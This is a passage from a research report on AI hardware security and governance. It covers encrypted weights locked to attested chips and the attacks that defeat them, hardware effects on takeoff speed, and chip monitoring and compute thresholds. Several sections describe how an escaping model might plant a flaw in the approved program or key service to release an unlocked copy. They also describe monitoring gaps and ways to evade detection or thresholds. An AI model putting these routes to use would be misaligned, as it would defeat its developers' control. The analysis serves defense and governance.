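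Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how to lock a model to chosen hardware. The developer encrypts the weights, puts the file in ordinary storage and gives the key to a separate key service. When a server starts, it loads an approved program into the protected environment. The hardware then signs an attestation, a report that identifies the program. The key service checks the report and returns the key in a form that only this environment can open. The program decrypts the weights and runs the model, and it must never send the weights out.

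Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* explains that each GPU contains a private signing key, which the manufacturer fuses into the chip and no software can read. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says the GPU can't provide the protection unless the server also has an Intel or AMD processor with matching security features. In one arrangement, the processor encrypts the data again and leaves it in ordinary memory for the GPU to collect and decrypt.

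#### What remains exposed

Sources disagree about whether the weights stay encrypted in the GPU's memory. *CloakLM* (2026) describes them as unencrypted in high-bandwidth memory, where the hardware controls which programs may read them, and argues that encrypting that memory would slow every access too much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, describe the weights as encrypted there too, but they tested the system's speed and not its security. The answer may depend on the GPU model. According to Nvidia's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, encrypts traffic between the processor and that memory.

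Outsiders have trouble settling such questions. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the H100's protections, reports that Nvidia's closed design makes it hard to judge whether those protections would withstand various attacks.

The key service may be an easier target than the chip. A cloud company's key service is the most convenient choice, but anyone who takes over the developer's administrator account can change the rules and request the key. The developer could instead run the service on its own machine, but would then have to build and defend that machine well. A third option is to generate the key inside the protected environment and never let it out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that a RAND report on securing weights in effect requires this for models that need protection from the most capable states.

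The approved program may also contain a bug that leaks the weights, or an attacker may insert one while engineers are building it. If the key service still accepts the old version after engineers fix the bug, an attacker can run that version and exploit it. An attacker can also steal the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak or the cipher to fail.

The encryption does make an egress limit more effective, because well-encrypted data looks random and can't be compressed. Under a cap of 10 GB a day, a thief would need 360 days to take the encrypted 3,600 GB model, compared with 26 days for an unencrypted copy compressed 14-fold.

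These measures protect the model only while it is answering requests. If training used ordinary servers, unencrypted copies may remain in backups and on researchers' machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying those copies once the encrypted version is ready, or also training inside a protected environment so that even the developer's staff never have direct access to the weights.

### Which chips support it, and at what cost

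In 2024, only two of the ten accelerators that Clifford and colleagues compared, Nvidia's H100 and H200, had a trusted execution environment. AMD's MI300, Google's TPU v4i and Cerebras's WSE-2 were among those without one.

Nvidia now offers confidential computing on its Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin GPUs. Its Vera Rubin NVL72 system protects 72 GPUs and 36 processors as a single unit, whereas the earlier HGX servers protect up to eight GPUs together. Eight GPUs have enough memory for most of the models discussed so far, including Kimi K3 on B300s. The blogger elsiejang1 writes in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* that Google's TPUs do not yet support confidential computing, and that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip they run on. Anthropic, for example, runs Claude on TPUs and Amazon's chips as well as Nvidia's, so encrypting the weights on its Nvidia servers would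 not stop a thief from taking them from a less protected machine.

Confidential computing slows a model down, but measurements of how much vary widely. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a fairly small cost on the H100, which shrank as the GPU handled more work at once. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) found a larger one with two models of 7 and 30 billion weights. The newer Blackwell systems did better:

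| Hardware | Task | Throughput lost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Inference | 4% to 8% | Chrapek and Copik |
| One H100 | Inference, many simultaneous requests | 11.5% to 20.2% | *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* |
| Four or eight B200s | Inference, well configured | About 1.5% to 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s | Training | 10% to 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
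| HGX B300 server | Inference | 1% to 7.5% | Nvidia |

Much of the difference may come from software. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode didn't slow the GPU's arithmetic, but it added about 12 microseconds to each instruction from the processor to the GPU because the machine had to encrypt it. Their test program sent about 181 instructions for each step of output, and confidential mode raised the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they bundled the instructions in advance, each step took 2.50 milliseconds without confidential mode and 2.59 with it. Serving programs that don't bundle instructions lost 30% to 40% of their speed in confidential mode.

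Encryption slows training more than it slows running a finished model, because GPUs constantly exchange results during training and the hardware encrypts that traffic too. A developer that wanted to protect a model from the start of training would therefore lose more performance than one that encrypted only the finished weights. Even so, a loss of 10% to 13% is small compared with losing the ability to copy the model at all.

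### What physical attacks have shown

Confidential computing is meant to keep data secret even from the company that owns the machine, but researchers with physical access to the hardware have repeatedly defeated it. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, reports that an attack called TEE.fail defeated the latest protections from all three leading chipmakers, cheaply and within minutes. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

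SecurityWeek reported that the team, from Purdue University and Georgia Tech, could extract secret keys from Intel's and AMD's protected environments, including the keys that sign attestations. With those keys, an attacker could also undermine Nvidia's scheme and run AI workloads unprotected while making them appear protected. A key service that accepted the forged attestation would release the key to the model's weights.

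These attacks are a greater concern on a customer's premises than in the developer's own guarded building, where an attacker would have to recruit an employee or get past security. AI companies want to install their models in both places. Nvidia describes an arrangement for customers' premises in which the model's provider keeps the keys and releases them only after a successful attestation. The customer then has the machine for months, so a customer that wanted the weights would have plenty of time to try to get them.

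### Locks against the three threats

All of these locks are most useful against a thief who has only the file, perhaps from a misplaced backup or a break-in to a storage server. A soft lock would be a nuisance, and a hard lock would stop the thief from using the model until they got the right kind of chip or guessed the key. Strong encryption would make the file useless unless the key leaked.

A state could buy the authorised chips, pay for retraining or recruit somebody who can change the key service's rules. Encryption still helps, because the state must compromise a few closely watched systems rather than any server that holds the weights. The developer can also log every use of the key. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

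An escaping model would face most of the same obstacles. If it sent out the encrypted file without the key, the copies would not run anywhere. Access to a server's files or command line wouldn't normally help, since the decrypted weights are inside the protected environment and the model's tools can run outside it. A model that has only software also couldn't carry out a physical attack unless it persuaded a person to do it. However, a model that writes code for its developer might work on the approved program or the key service. It could then introduce a flaw that lets an unlocked copy out, and the locks would not stop that copy from spreading.

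The key service also has to check where it is sending the key. A genuine chip running the approved program might be in somebody else's data centre, so the developer should keep a list of permitted machines as well as permitted software.

Locks do little to prevent misuse of the developer's own machines. A model running on an authorised server can still sabotage research or deceive its users. Confidential computing may make some kinds of monitoring harder, because it disables debugging and profiling tools inside the protected environment. The developer would have to build its monitoring into the approved program or inspect the model's inputs and outputs elsewhere.

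The key service could at least limit unauthorised copies. Every new server needs the key before it can load the weights, so a sudden rise in requests would reveal that someone, or the model, was starting extra copies. The developer could refuse those requests, but copies already running would continue because Nvidia's attestation normally happens only once, at startup. Withdrawing the key affects only the locked model, unlike shutting off the chips remotely.

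### Designed locks compared with physical ones

Locking a digital model to chosen hardware leaves a perfect digital copy in existence, and the lock depends on many people and components. Someone who gets the key to the encrypted model has an exact copy at once and can run it on any suitable GPUs. Uncopyable hardware has no key for an employee to leak, and a self-trained device may have no file to steal. Someone who wants to copy a mortal model must measure or imitate a particular device, and may end up with a flawed version.

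| | Encrypted digital model | Hardwired chip | Device that trained itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | Yes, encrypted | Yes, in the original file | Only by training other devices or distilling the model |
| Moving to new hardware | Release the key to the new machine | Manufacture new chips | Train a new device |
| Withdrawing permission | Stop releasing the key | Recover or switch off the chips | Recover or switch off the device |
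| What a thief needs | The file and its key, or a flaw in the protection | The original file, or the chip | The device, or enough of its answers |
| What one successful theft yields | Exact copies without limit | Exact copies if the thief gets the file | Probably an imperfect copy at first |

The encrypted version is much more practical for a developer of large models. If a server fails, another can load the same weights within minutes. If testers find a dangerous flaw, the developer can retrain the model, encrypt the new version and stop releasing the key to the old one.

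Distillation gets around both designed and physical locks. Encryption is least effective against theft by insiders who control the keys and by states with physical access to the servers. Mortal hardware would offer more protection in those cases, because there would be no key to hand over, but only as long as the developer resisted making a digital backup.

Engineers could also combine the two approaches by filling a programmable analog chip from an encrypted file and releasing the key only to approved machines. This would protect the file in storage but not the conductances on the chip, which an intruder might still measure.

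## How hardware affects the speed of AI takeoff

The choice of hardware may affect how soon a better model replaces the current one, because AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. They warn that automation could compress years of progress into months. They expect an intelligence explosion to come from software, because a developer can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new hardware typically requires years of manufacturing and construction.

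Hardware would affect how many copies of a new model could start work, how fast each one could run, and whether the copies could share what they learned. It would also affect how easily engineers could switch to a new kind of model.

### The chips already installed

Chan and colleagues estimate how many AI researchers a developer could run on the chips it already has. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on research tasks with a limit of eight hours, roughly a working day:

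10¹³ tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researchers

Allowing for a tenfold error either way, existing chips could run 2 million to 200 million AI researchers. This estimate assumes that expert-level models would need about as much computing power to run as today's models. The researchers could all start work as soon as the developer had a good enough model, because the chips are already in place. This hardware overhang is so large because GPUs can run almost any model.

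A model that needed a new kind of chip would have no such workforce until factories had made the chips. The time until the new chips matched the existing stock would be roughly

T = L + S ÷ (g × P)

where L is the lead time before the first deliveries, S is the number of chips in the existing stock, P is the number of new chips the factories make each month, and g is how much work each new chip does compared with an existing one. Suppose the stock is 10 million chips and factories make 500,000 a month. If the new chip is ten times as good, the wait is the lead time plus two months. If it is only as good as the old one, the wait is the lead time plus 20 months.

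| Lead time | Same efficiency | 10 times as efficient | 100 times as efficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 months | 2 months | 6 days |
| 6 months | 26 months | 8 months | 6.2 months |
| 12 months | 32 months | 14 months | 12.2 months |
| 24 months | 44 months | 26 months | 24.2 months |

Ordinary chips are already in production, so factories could use them to double the stock of computing power in 20 months. A chip ten times as efficient would get there sooner only if its lead time were under 18 months. When the lead time is long, further gains in efficiency make little difference. With a lead time of a year, going from 10 times to 100 times as efficient saves less than two months.

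These are round numbers for illustration, and the real stock passed 15 million H100-equivalents in January. The model gives the new chip the factories' entire output from the first day, although production usually takes months to build up and other customers want the same capacity. It ignores the ordinary chips that factories would keep making during the wait. After a year there would be 16 million ordinary chips, and the new chip would need 3.2 months to match them instead of two. The model also leaves out memory, power, buildings, software and the risk that the first version of a design doesn't work. For a single developer, S and P should be its own stock and share of production.

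The efficiency gain is hard to estimate because a chip can be much faster for one user without producing much more output in total. Taalas's HC1 is about 70 times as fast as Nvidia's H200 for a single user, but an H200 can serve many users at once, which narrows the gap in total output.

An overhang could also help a model outside its developer's control. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) warn in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that a stolen or escaped model might keep improving itself and become extremely dangerous only after months or years. Even the 15,000 H100-equivalents that an escaped model might seize are far fewer than developers use to train a leading model. A model that ran only on a rare chip would have almost no hardware available to it.

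### How long new chips take now

Designing an advanced AI chip commonly takes two years or more, and the wafers then spend several months in the factory. Chip designers currently also have to wait for manufacturing capacity. Most advanced AI chips come from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. Its chief executive, C. C. Wei, recently told customers that the company had no extra wafers. Shilov (2026), in *'Remember his face'*, reports that Wei blamed a shortage of chipmaking tools. Rißka, in *TSMC, Samsung und Intel*, reported in June that TSMC expected to fall short of demand for years, and that neither Samsung nor Intel could make up the difference.

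Packaging is a separate bottleneck. TSMC's CoWoS process mounts processors and high-bandwidth memory side by side on a shared base. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) describes shortages of both CoWoS capacity and TSMC's most advanced wafers, with Nvidia and Apple taking most of the supply. According to AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), TSMC plans to double its packaging capacity by 2028, from an estimated 130,000 wafers a month at the end of this year to 260,000. That expansion depends on equipment that takes eight months to deliver, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* reported this month that Broadcom, which designs custom AI chips with other companies, is also short of optical components and circuit boards.

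Some specialised chips would avoid part of this queue. The HC1 doesn't need high-bandwidth memory, and neither do Cerebras's wafers when the whole model fits on them. But both still need wafers from TSMC, and when wafers are scarce, efficiency per wafer is what matters. Kimi K3 takes up 59 wafers on Cerebras's machines. It also fits on eight Nvidia B300s, whose processors use about a quarter of one wafer, not counting their memory. The Cerebras machines answer much faster, but a developer that wanted to run as many copies as possible could run far more on GPUs.

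Analog and neuromorphic chips can often be made in older factories, but those are busy too. Chen (2026), in *AI hands foundries pricing power*, finds that AI has tightened the supply of older 8-inch wafers because data centres need so many power-management and other supporting chips. Liu (2026), in *Chip lead times extend as cloud AI squeezes capacity*, reports lead times of six months for some of Analog Devices' products and 52 weeks for STMicroelectronics' microcontrollers. These components can't run large AI models, but an analog or neuromorphic AI chip might have to compete with them for factory space.

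Production of new kinds of hardware also starts very low. If factories could make only 5,000 of a new chip a month, and each chip were as good as ten GPUs, it would take almost 17 years to match a stock of 10 million GPUs.

### Faster thinking

Hardware that produces tokens faster shortens only the part of research that consists of thinking and writing. If that part takes up a fraction f of a project, and the new hardware makes it s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

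1 ÷ (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose an AI agent spends five hours planning and programming, then waits five hours for an experiment to finish. Hardware that runs the agent ten times as fast would shorten the project from 10 hours to 5.5, so research would go 1.8 times as fast. Even if the planning and programming took no time, the project would take five hours.

| Share of time spent thinking and writing | 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Upper limit |
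|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

Cerebras's wafers already run AI models roughly ten times as fast as typical GPU services. A hundredfold speedup would need something closer to a hardwired chip, and the only working example so far contains a small model.

A developer could instead run ten ordinary copies at once to test ten independent ideas, but ten copies can't always do the work of one fast copy. Chan and colleagues point out that parallel researchers may duplicate one another's work, and that some problems have steps that must be done in sequence. Fast hardware is therefore most useful for long chains of reasoning in which each step depends on the last.

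Training is the longest delay in developing a new AI model. Chan and colleagues note that leading training runs can take three months or more, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* lists training time as one of the two main obstacles to a rapid takeoff. The HC1 and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip can't train a new model, but they could free up hardware that can. If half of a developer's GPUs were running AI researchers, moving those researchers to other chips would double the GPUs available for experiments and training. Developers might also avoid some long runs by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained.

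Faster AI researchers would probably change how they work, too. With plenty of time to think, they could plan experiments more carefully, run smaller ones and stop unpromising ones early. The table holds experiment time fixed, so it may understate the benefit of their speed.

### Whether a shortage of chips would stop a software takeoff

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) distinguishes between the computing power used to run AI researchers, to run their experiments and to train the next model. A shortage in any of the three could hold back progress, and a new chip might relieve the shortage in only one.

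Extra copies of an AI researcher may also be held up by tasks they can't do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models greater efficiency as letting the same chips supply more research effort, and greater capability as shrinking the share of tasks that only humans can do. Research needs a mix of tasks, and doing more of one can't fully make up for doing too little of another. A more efficient chip would run more copies of the AI but wouldn't make them more capable, so a developer might need to use the extra computing power to train a better model before seeing much benefit.

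Most of the debate concerns experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the objection with a standard formula from economics:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the speed of software progress, K is computing power and L is the amount of research labour, human or AI, all relative to today. (L is no longer the lead time.) The number ρ measures how well labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, no amount of labour can push progress past

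2^(−1/ρ) × K

Estimates of ρ for other parts of the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. With today's computing power, these values give a ceiling of roughly 2 to 100 times the current speed. An estimate for American manufacturing, −0.4, gives a ceiling of about 6 times the current speed.

By the same formula, better chips would matter most once progress has reached the ceiling, when doubling the computing power doubles the speed of progress. If ρ is zero, there is no ceiling, and doubling the computing power raises the speed by only about 40%. People who expect a shortage of chips to block a software takeoff should therefore expect the largest speedup from a much better chip.

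Forethought considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks ρ for AI research is probably between −0.2 and 0. Economists' estimates measure what happens when a factory hires more workers, whereas AI researchers would also become smarter and faster. The median guess of eight AI researchers in a survey was that progress would be six times as fast if every employee were as good as the best one. Better algorithms would also let a developer run more experiments on the same chips.

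A sceptic can reply that only experiments close in size to the largest models matter, and that those models grow as fast as the algorithms improve. Forethought answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips over the past ten years, making such experiments scarcer, yet software has kept improving. This is a good reason to doubt that such experiments are strictly necessary, though progress might have been faster with more of them.

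In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, which is above 1 if labour can readily replace computing power and below 1 if it can't. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used far more of it per employee, which gave an estimate of 2.58. But the cost of one experiment on a model near the frontier rose faster than wages. When they counted those experiments instead of raw computing power, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

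The two estimates imply opposite futures, and the data can't show which is right. The data consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company for one year. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, which means the number of frontier experiments never changed.

Some software improvements may also work only at large scale. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind most language models, which brings large gains with a lot of computing power but small ones with little. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says this could make fast software progress difficult without larger training runs, but calls the evidence shaky.

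#### How fast the models say progress could go

Most forecasts of a software takeoff hold the amount of hardware fixed and ask whether the number of AIs doing research would grow faster than new ideas became harder to find. Progress accelerates if r, the returns to research effort, is above 1. Chan and colleagues use figures from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Its central estimates of r for three areas of AI research run from 1.2 to 1.9, but in two of the three, the range of uncertainty extends below 1.

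Using the average of those estimates, Chan and colleagues calculate that each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. This calculation assumes full automation and no shortage of chips or data.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* reaches the slightly more cautious conclusion that AI progress could easily be more than three times as fast over a year, and possibly more than ten times, but not 30 times without a major change in how AI works. In its work on bottlenecks, Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year.

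According to Cunningham and colleagues, the takeoff had not begun by mid-2026. They calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many tests, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain is 9%, though it has been rising.

All these forecasts assume hardware that can run each new model as soon as it is ready. A takeoff on a scarce new chip would begin with fewer AIs doing research and fewer experiments, and both would grow only as fast as factories could make more of the chips.

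### Learning shared among copies

Digital models learn quickly partly because many copies can learn at once. During training, each copy works through different examples and calculates how every weight should change. The system then averages the changes and gives the result to all the copies:

new weight = old weight + (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ) ÷ n

where d₁ is the change that the first copy proposes, and so on. If three copies propose changes of +0.03, +0.01 and −0.01, all three raise the weight by 0.01. Each copy has learned something from all the examples, although it processed only a third of them.

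A leading model may train on 100,000 chips for three months, which would take a single chip 25,000 years. To match this, a device that could learn only from its own experience would have to be enormously fast or learn from far fewer examples. Learning from far fewer examples seems possible, since brains do it, but no one has built a machine that does it at this scale.

Sharing weights also transfers a lot of information. At 16 bits per weight, one update to a trillion-weight model contains 16 trillion bits, equal to 160 billion sentences of 100 bits each. Much of this information is redundant, but talking is still a very slow substitute.

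Devices that trained themselves can't share learning this way, because the same weight has a different effect on each one. In the earlier example of two faulty devices, device A needed a weight of 0.5 and device B a weight of 0.75 to give the correct output of 0.6. If both used the average weight, 0.625, device A would output 0.75 and device B 0.5, so both would be wrong. In a large network, a given connection might not even serve the same purpose on two devices.

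Analog chips programmed from a file have less of this problem. The developer can use digital computers to combine what the copies learn, then write the new weights to every chip, though frequent rewriting would be slow.

The loss would be smaller once the models were trained and their weights fixed. Device-bound researchers could still share results as text and code, as AI agents already do. If one invented a better training method, it could send the others a short program. A laboratory of such machines would be more like a human one, where colleagues exchange findings easily but every new member needs a long education. Distillation could shorten a new machine's training but not eliminate it.

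### Switching to a new kind of model

An AI researcher might invent a better kind of model that runs badly on its developer's chips. On GPUs, fixing this mostly takes new software. For example, engineers had Kimi K3's unusual design running on several companies' chips within days of its release. A chip tuned to one model design might run the new model slowly, and a hardwired chip couldn't run it at all. This inflexibility would hinder experiments most, because researchers need to try many designs that will turn out to be useless.

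Specialised chips can be worthwhile even if they are useful only briefly. Suppose a GPU is useful for four years, and a specialised chip does ten times as much work each month. The specialised chip does as much work in its first 4.8 months as the GPU does in its lifetime. If model designs stayed the same for a year, the specialised chip would do 2.5 times the GPU's lifetime work in that year.

A fast takeoff would shorten the cards' useful life. At Chan and colleagues' starting rate of one doubling every 4.5 months, software would improve by 36% during the two months that Taalas says it needs to turn a finished model into working cards. At ten times that rate, software would improve about 22-fold, and the cards would contain a badly outdated model when they arrived. They could still do routine work, but the leading AIs doing research would probably run on GPUs.

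Specialised hardware could also slow a takeoff by influencing what developers study. A company that had spent billions of dollars on chips for one kind of model would have a strong reason to keep refining that kind of model, even if another had more potential. AI that could write good software for any chip would weaken this effect, except where the model was fixed in the circuitry.

### AI that designs and makes chips

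AI can help produce more AI by improving software, designing better chips or speeding up chip production. Software improvements take effect soonest. Chan and colleagues note that AI already assists with chip design, and suggest that it could speed up robotics and so help automate production.

Faster design could bring a new chip into use during a takeoff instead of after it. Suppose design takes 24 months, and manufacture and installation take another eight. If AI reduces the design time to two months, the lead time falls from 32 months to ten. In the earlier example, a tenfold better chip would then match the existing stock after 12 months instead of 34. If the takeoff lasted a year and a half, as the AI Futures Project estimates, only the chip designed in two months would arrive in time to accelerate it. Eliminating the remaining design time would save only two more months, and manufacturing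 would account for nearly all of the delay that was left.

A very efficient chip with a long lead time could have a more dramatic effect. If it were 100 times as good as a GPU but took two years to arrive, it would contribute nothing until then. After that, the factories in the example would add the equivalent of the original stock every six days. Power and data-centre space might limit the increase, although a more efficient chip would use less of both for the same work.

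Better production is the slowest of these improvements because it requires new factories and tools. As Wei's complaint suggests, TSMC can't expand faster than its toolmakers, which depend on their own suppliers. AI could design a better chipmaking machine in a week, but people or robots would still have to build it, install it and get it working.

Economists' models suggest that progress in several industries at once could nevertheless lead to explosive growth. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin et al., 2026) models both how research in one field helps another and how a richer economy pays for more research. In a simple simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Real growth can't be infinite, so the result means only that the model predicts extremely rapid growth by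 then.

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the paper, had earlier studied takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, which models AI as improving continuously with more training compute and better algorithms. He predicted that about three years would pass between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them, according to *Davidson on takeoff speeds*. He expected significantly superhuman AI to follow within another year. New chips could affect a takeoff of that length, because a developer would have time to go through three or four generations of hardware. In a software takeoff lasting a few months, the developer would have to use the chips it already had.

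### The assumptions that decide the outcome

The effect of hardware on takeoff speed depends mostly on whether the best AI could run on GPUs. Even if hardwired or brain-like chips existed, developers could still use the millions of GPUs they already have. Specialised hardware would slow a takeoff only if the most capable AI depended on it. Even then, GPUs might be able to simulate the specialised chips. If a GPU could do a hundredth of the work of one of these chips, 15 million GPUs would be equivalent to 150,000 of them, which might be more than factories could make in the first year.

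A device that had trained itself would be much harder to simulate. A takeoff that depended on such devices would probably be slow, because the developer would have few of them at first, would have to teach each one and couldn't combine their weights. This scenario is the strongest reason to think a change of hardware would slow AI down. It is also the least likely scenario, because a company would have to prefer devices with all these disadvantages to digital models that were improving quickly.

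A jump in speed is easier to imagine. It would require a chip that was much more efficient per wafer, could run new models without months of delay, and was already in mass production when AI became good enough to automate research. Companies have a commercial reason to make such chips anyway, because they would reduce the cost of serving customers. A developer that had installed a million of them for its chatbot could switch them to AI research in a day.

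The size of the jump would depend on what was limiting research. If AI researchers were waiting for experiments, faster inference alone would help little, while a better training chip could speed up progress almost in proportion to its efficiency. If ideas and programming were the limit, fast inference chips would matter more. Developers know how they divide their chips between these uses, but Cunningham and colleagues list that division among the biggest gaps in the public data.

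## Monitoring, restricting and shutting down specialised hardware

A government that wanted to slow a takeoff, or to limit where an escaped model could run, could try to control AI chips. Researchers call this compute governance. Chips are easier to control than model weights or ideas because a government can count chips and stop them at a border.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons for governing AI through hardware. Large training runs need big buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Suppliers can refuse to sell advanced chips to particular buyers. Regulators can use the number of calculations as a rough measure of what a model can do.

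AI hardware is easier to monitor and restrict because it has so few suppliers. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates advanced packaging. Three companies make high-bandwidth memory, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. Even so, nobody has a full inventory. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of an estimated 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. It looked only for large sites, and a government with inspectors could presumably find more.

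### Makers and factories

Wafer-scale engines are probably as easy to control as GPUs, because one company designs them, TSMC makes them, and the machines are large, expensive and few. But neither Cerebras's wafers nor Taalas's HC1 chip needs high-bandwidth memory, so monitors who tracked only memory and its packaging would miss both. Monitors would also have to count wafers at TSMC.

If models were hardwired into chips, a government could require a licence for each model as well as for each chip, because the foundry would need new masks for every model. A foundry that makes GPUs can't know which models they will run.

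Analog and neuromorphic chips might escape these controls if older factories could make them. Heidelberg's BrainScaleS-2 uses a decades-old 65-nanometre process, but IBM's NorthPole, which runs modern language models, uses a 12-nanometre process, and Intel's Loihi 2 uses an even more advanced one. Ansari cites a count showing that fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023.

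Export rules on factory equipment are also weaker for older processes. According to eCFR's *The Commerce Control List*, the main American entry for lithography covers extreme-ultraviolet machines, and covers older types only if they can print features of 45 nanometres or less with very accurate alignment. A factory could probably make 65-nanometre chips with tools outside that entry. But it would have to make an enormous number of them to matter, because storing a trillion weights would take 7.6 million BrainScaleS-2 chips.

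*Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) describes the neuromorphic supply chain as young, with small production runs and high design costs. That makes the few existing makers easy to monitor, but they are few mainly because the market is small, and a successful product would attract others.

The American list also restricts exports of certain scanning electron microscopes for recovering chip designs, wherever the buyer is. A laboratory might need such a microscope to read the weights of a hardwired chip.

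### Detection by electricity use

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably find data centres above 10 megawatts, mainly by their cooling equipment, but may miss smaller ones. The computing power that would fit just below that limit is

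C = (10,000 ÷ 1.3) × e

where C is in H100s and e is how much more work the hardware does per unit of energy than an H100. Today's H100s give about 7,700. Hardware 100 times as efficient would give 770,000, about 5% of the world's stock in January. Ordinary chips are also getting harder to find this way. Their performance per watt rises about 1.6-fold a year, so a site of the same size could do ten times as much work after five years.

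For large models, hardwired chips look harder to detect than today's neuromorphic chips because they would draw less power in total. Neuromorphic chips use little power individually, but a large model needs many of them. NorthPole draws 42 watts per card in the test that Kashif and colleagues describe, so the 3,700 cards needed for a trillion-weight model would draw about 155 kilowatts. Even if a BrainScaleS-2 chip used only one watt, the 7.6 million needed would draw 7.6 megawatts. Taalas expects its next generation of hardwired chips to fit a trillion weights on 50 cards, which would draw 10 kilowatts at the HC1's 200 watts per card.

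However, an ordinary house could power 500 future devices as efficient as a brain. At 20 watts each, they would use no more electricity than those 50 cards.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests that inspectors could also check suppliers' records, because data centres buy many specialised components besides AI chips, and compare buildings with their plans to find hidden rooms. Researchers counted about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023, few enough to visit. Below that size, the number of candidate buildings grows quickly, and a cool, low-power machine would need fewer of the components that inspectors could trace.

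### Counting training operations

Some rules apply only to models whose training took more than a set number of operations. The European Union's AI Act sets the threshold at 10²⁵, above which developers must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A 2023 US executive order required reports above 10²⁶ operations, but a new order revoked it in January 2025.

By the usual rule of six operations per weight per token, a 70-billion-weight model trained on 15 trillion tokens takes

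6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

and falls just below the European threshold. A trillion-weight model trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁵, six times the threshold. (For a mixture-of-experts model, only the weights used for each token count.)

Ansari points out that regulators rely on developers to report these figures and have no independent technical way to check them. A developer can also train a large model, never release it, and distil it into a smaller one that stays below the threshold. The thresholds go out of date too, because better methods reach the same ability with fewer operations.

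#### Spikes and physics

Spiking networks make the operation count ambiguous. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. A GPU performs a million multiplications and about a million additions each time it runs the layer. In a spiking version, only the inputs that fire require additions. If 2% fire at each step, the chip performs 20,000 additions per step, or 200,000 if it needs ten steps to reach an answer. A regulator could count these additions or the roughly two million operations that a GPU would have needed, which is about ten times as many.

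An analog array computes through currents that flow and add up, but a regulator could still count one multiplication for each device. For a tangle of nanowires, there may be no agreed way to count operations. The number of operations needed to simulate the tangle would depend on how closely the simulation had to match it, and could far exceed the useful work the device did.

Counting training compute fails mainly for devices that train themselves. The HC1, NorthPole and programmable analog chips all run models that engineers trained on ordinary computers, where the usual count applies. Devices that train themselves may also keep learning in use, in which case training has no end point at which to total the compute.

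### Energy and delay per token

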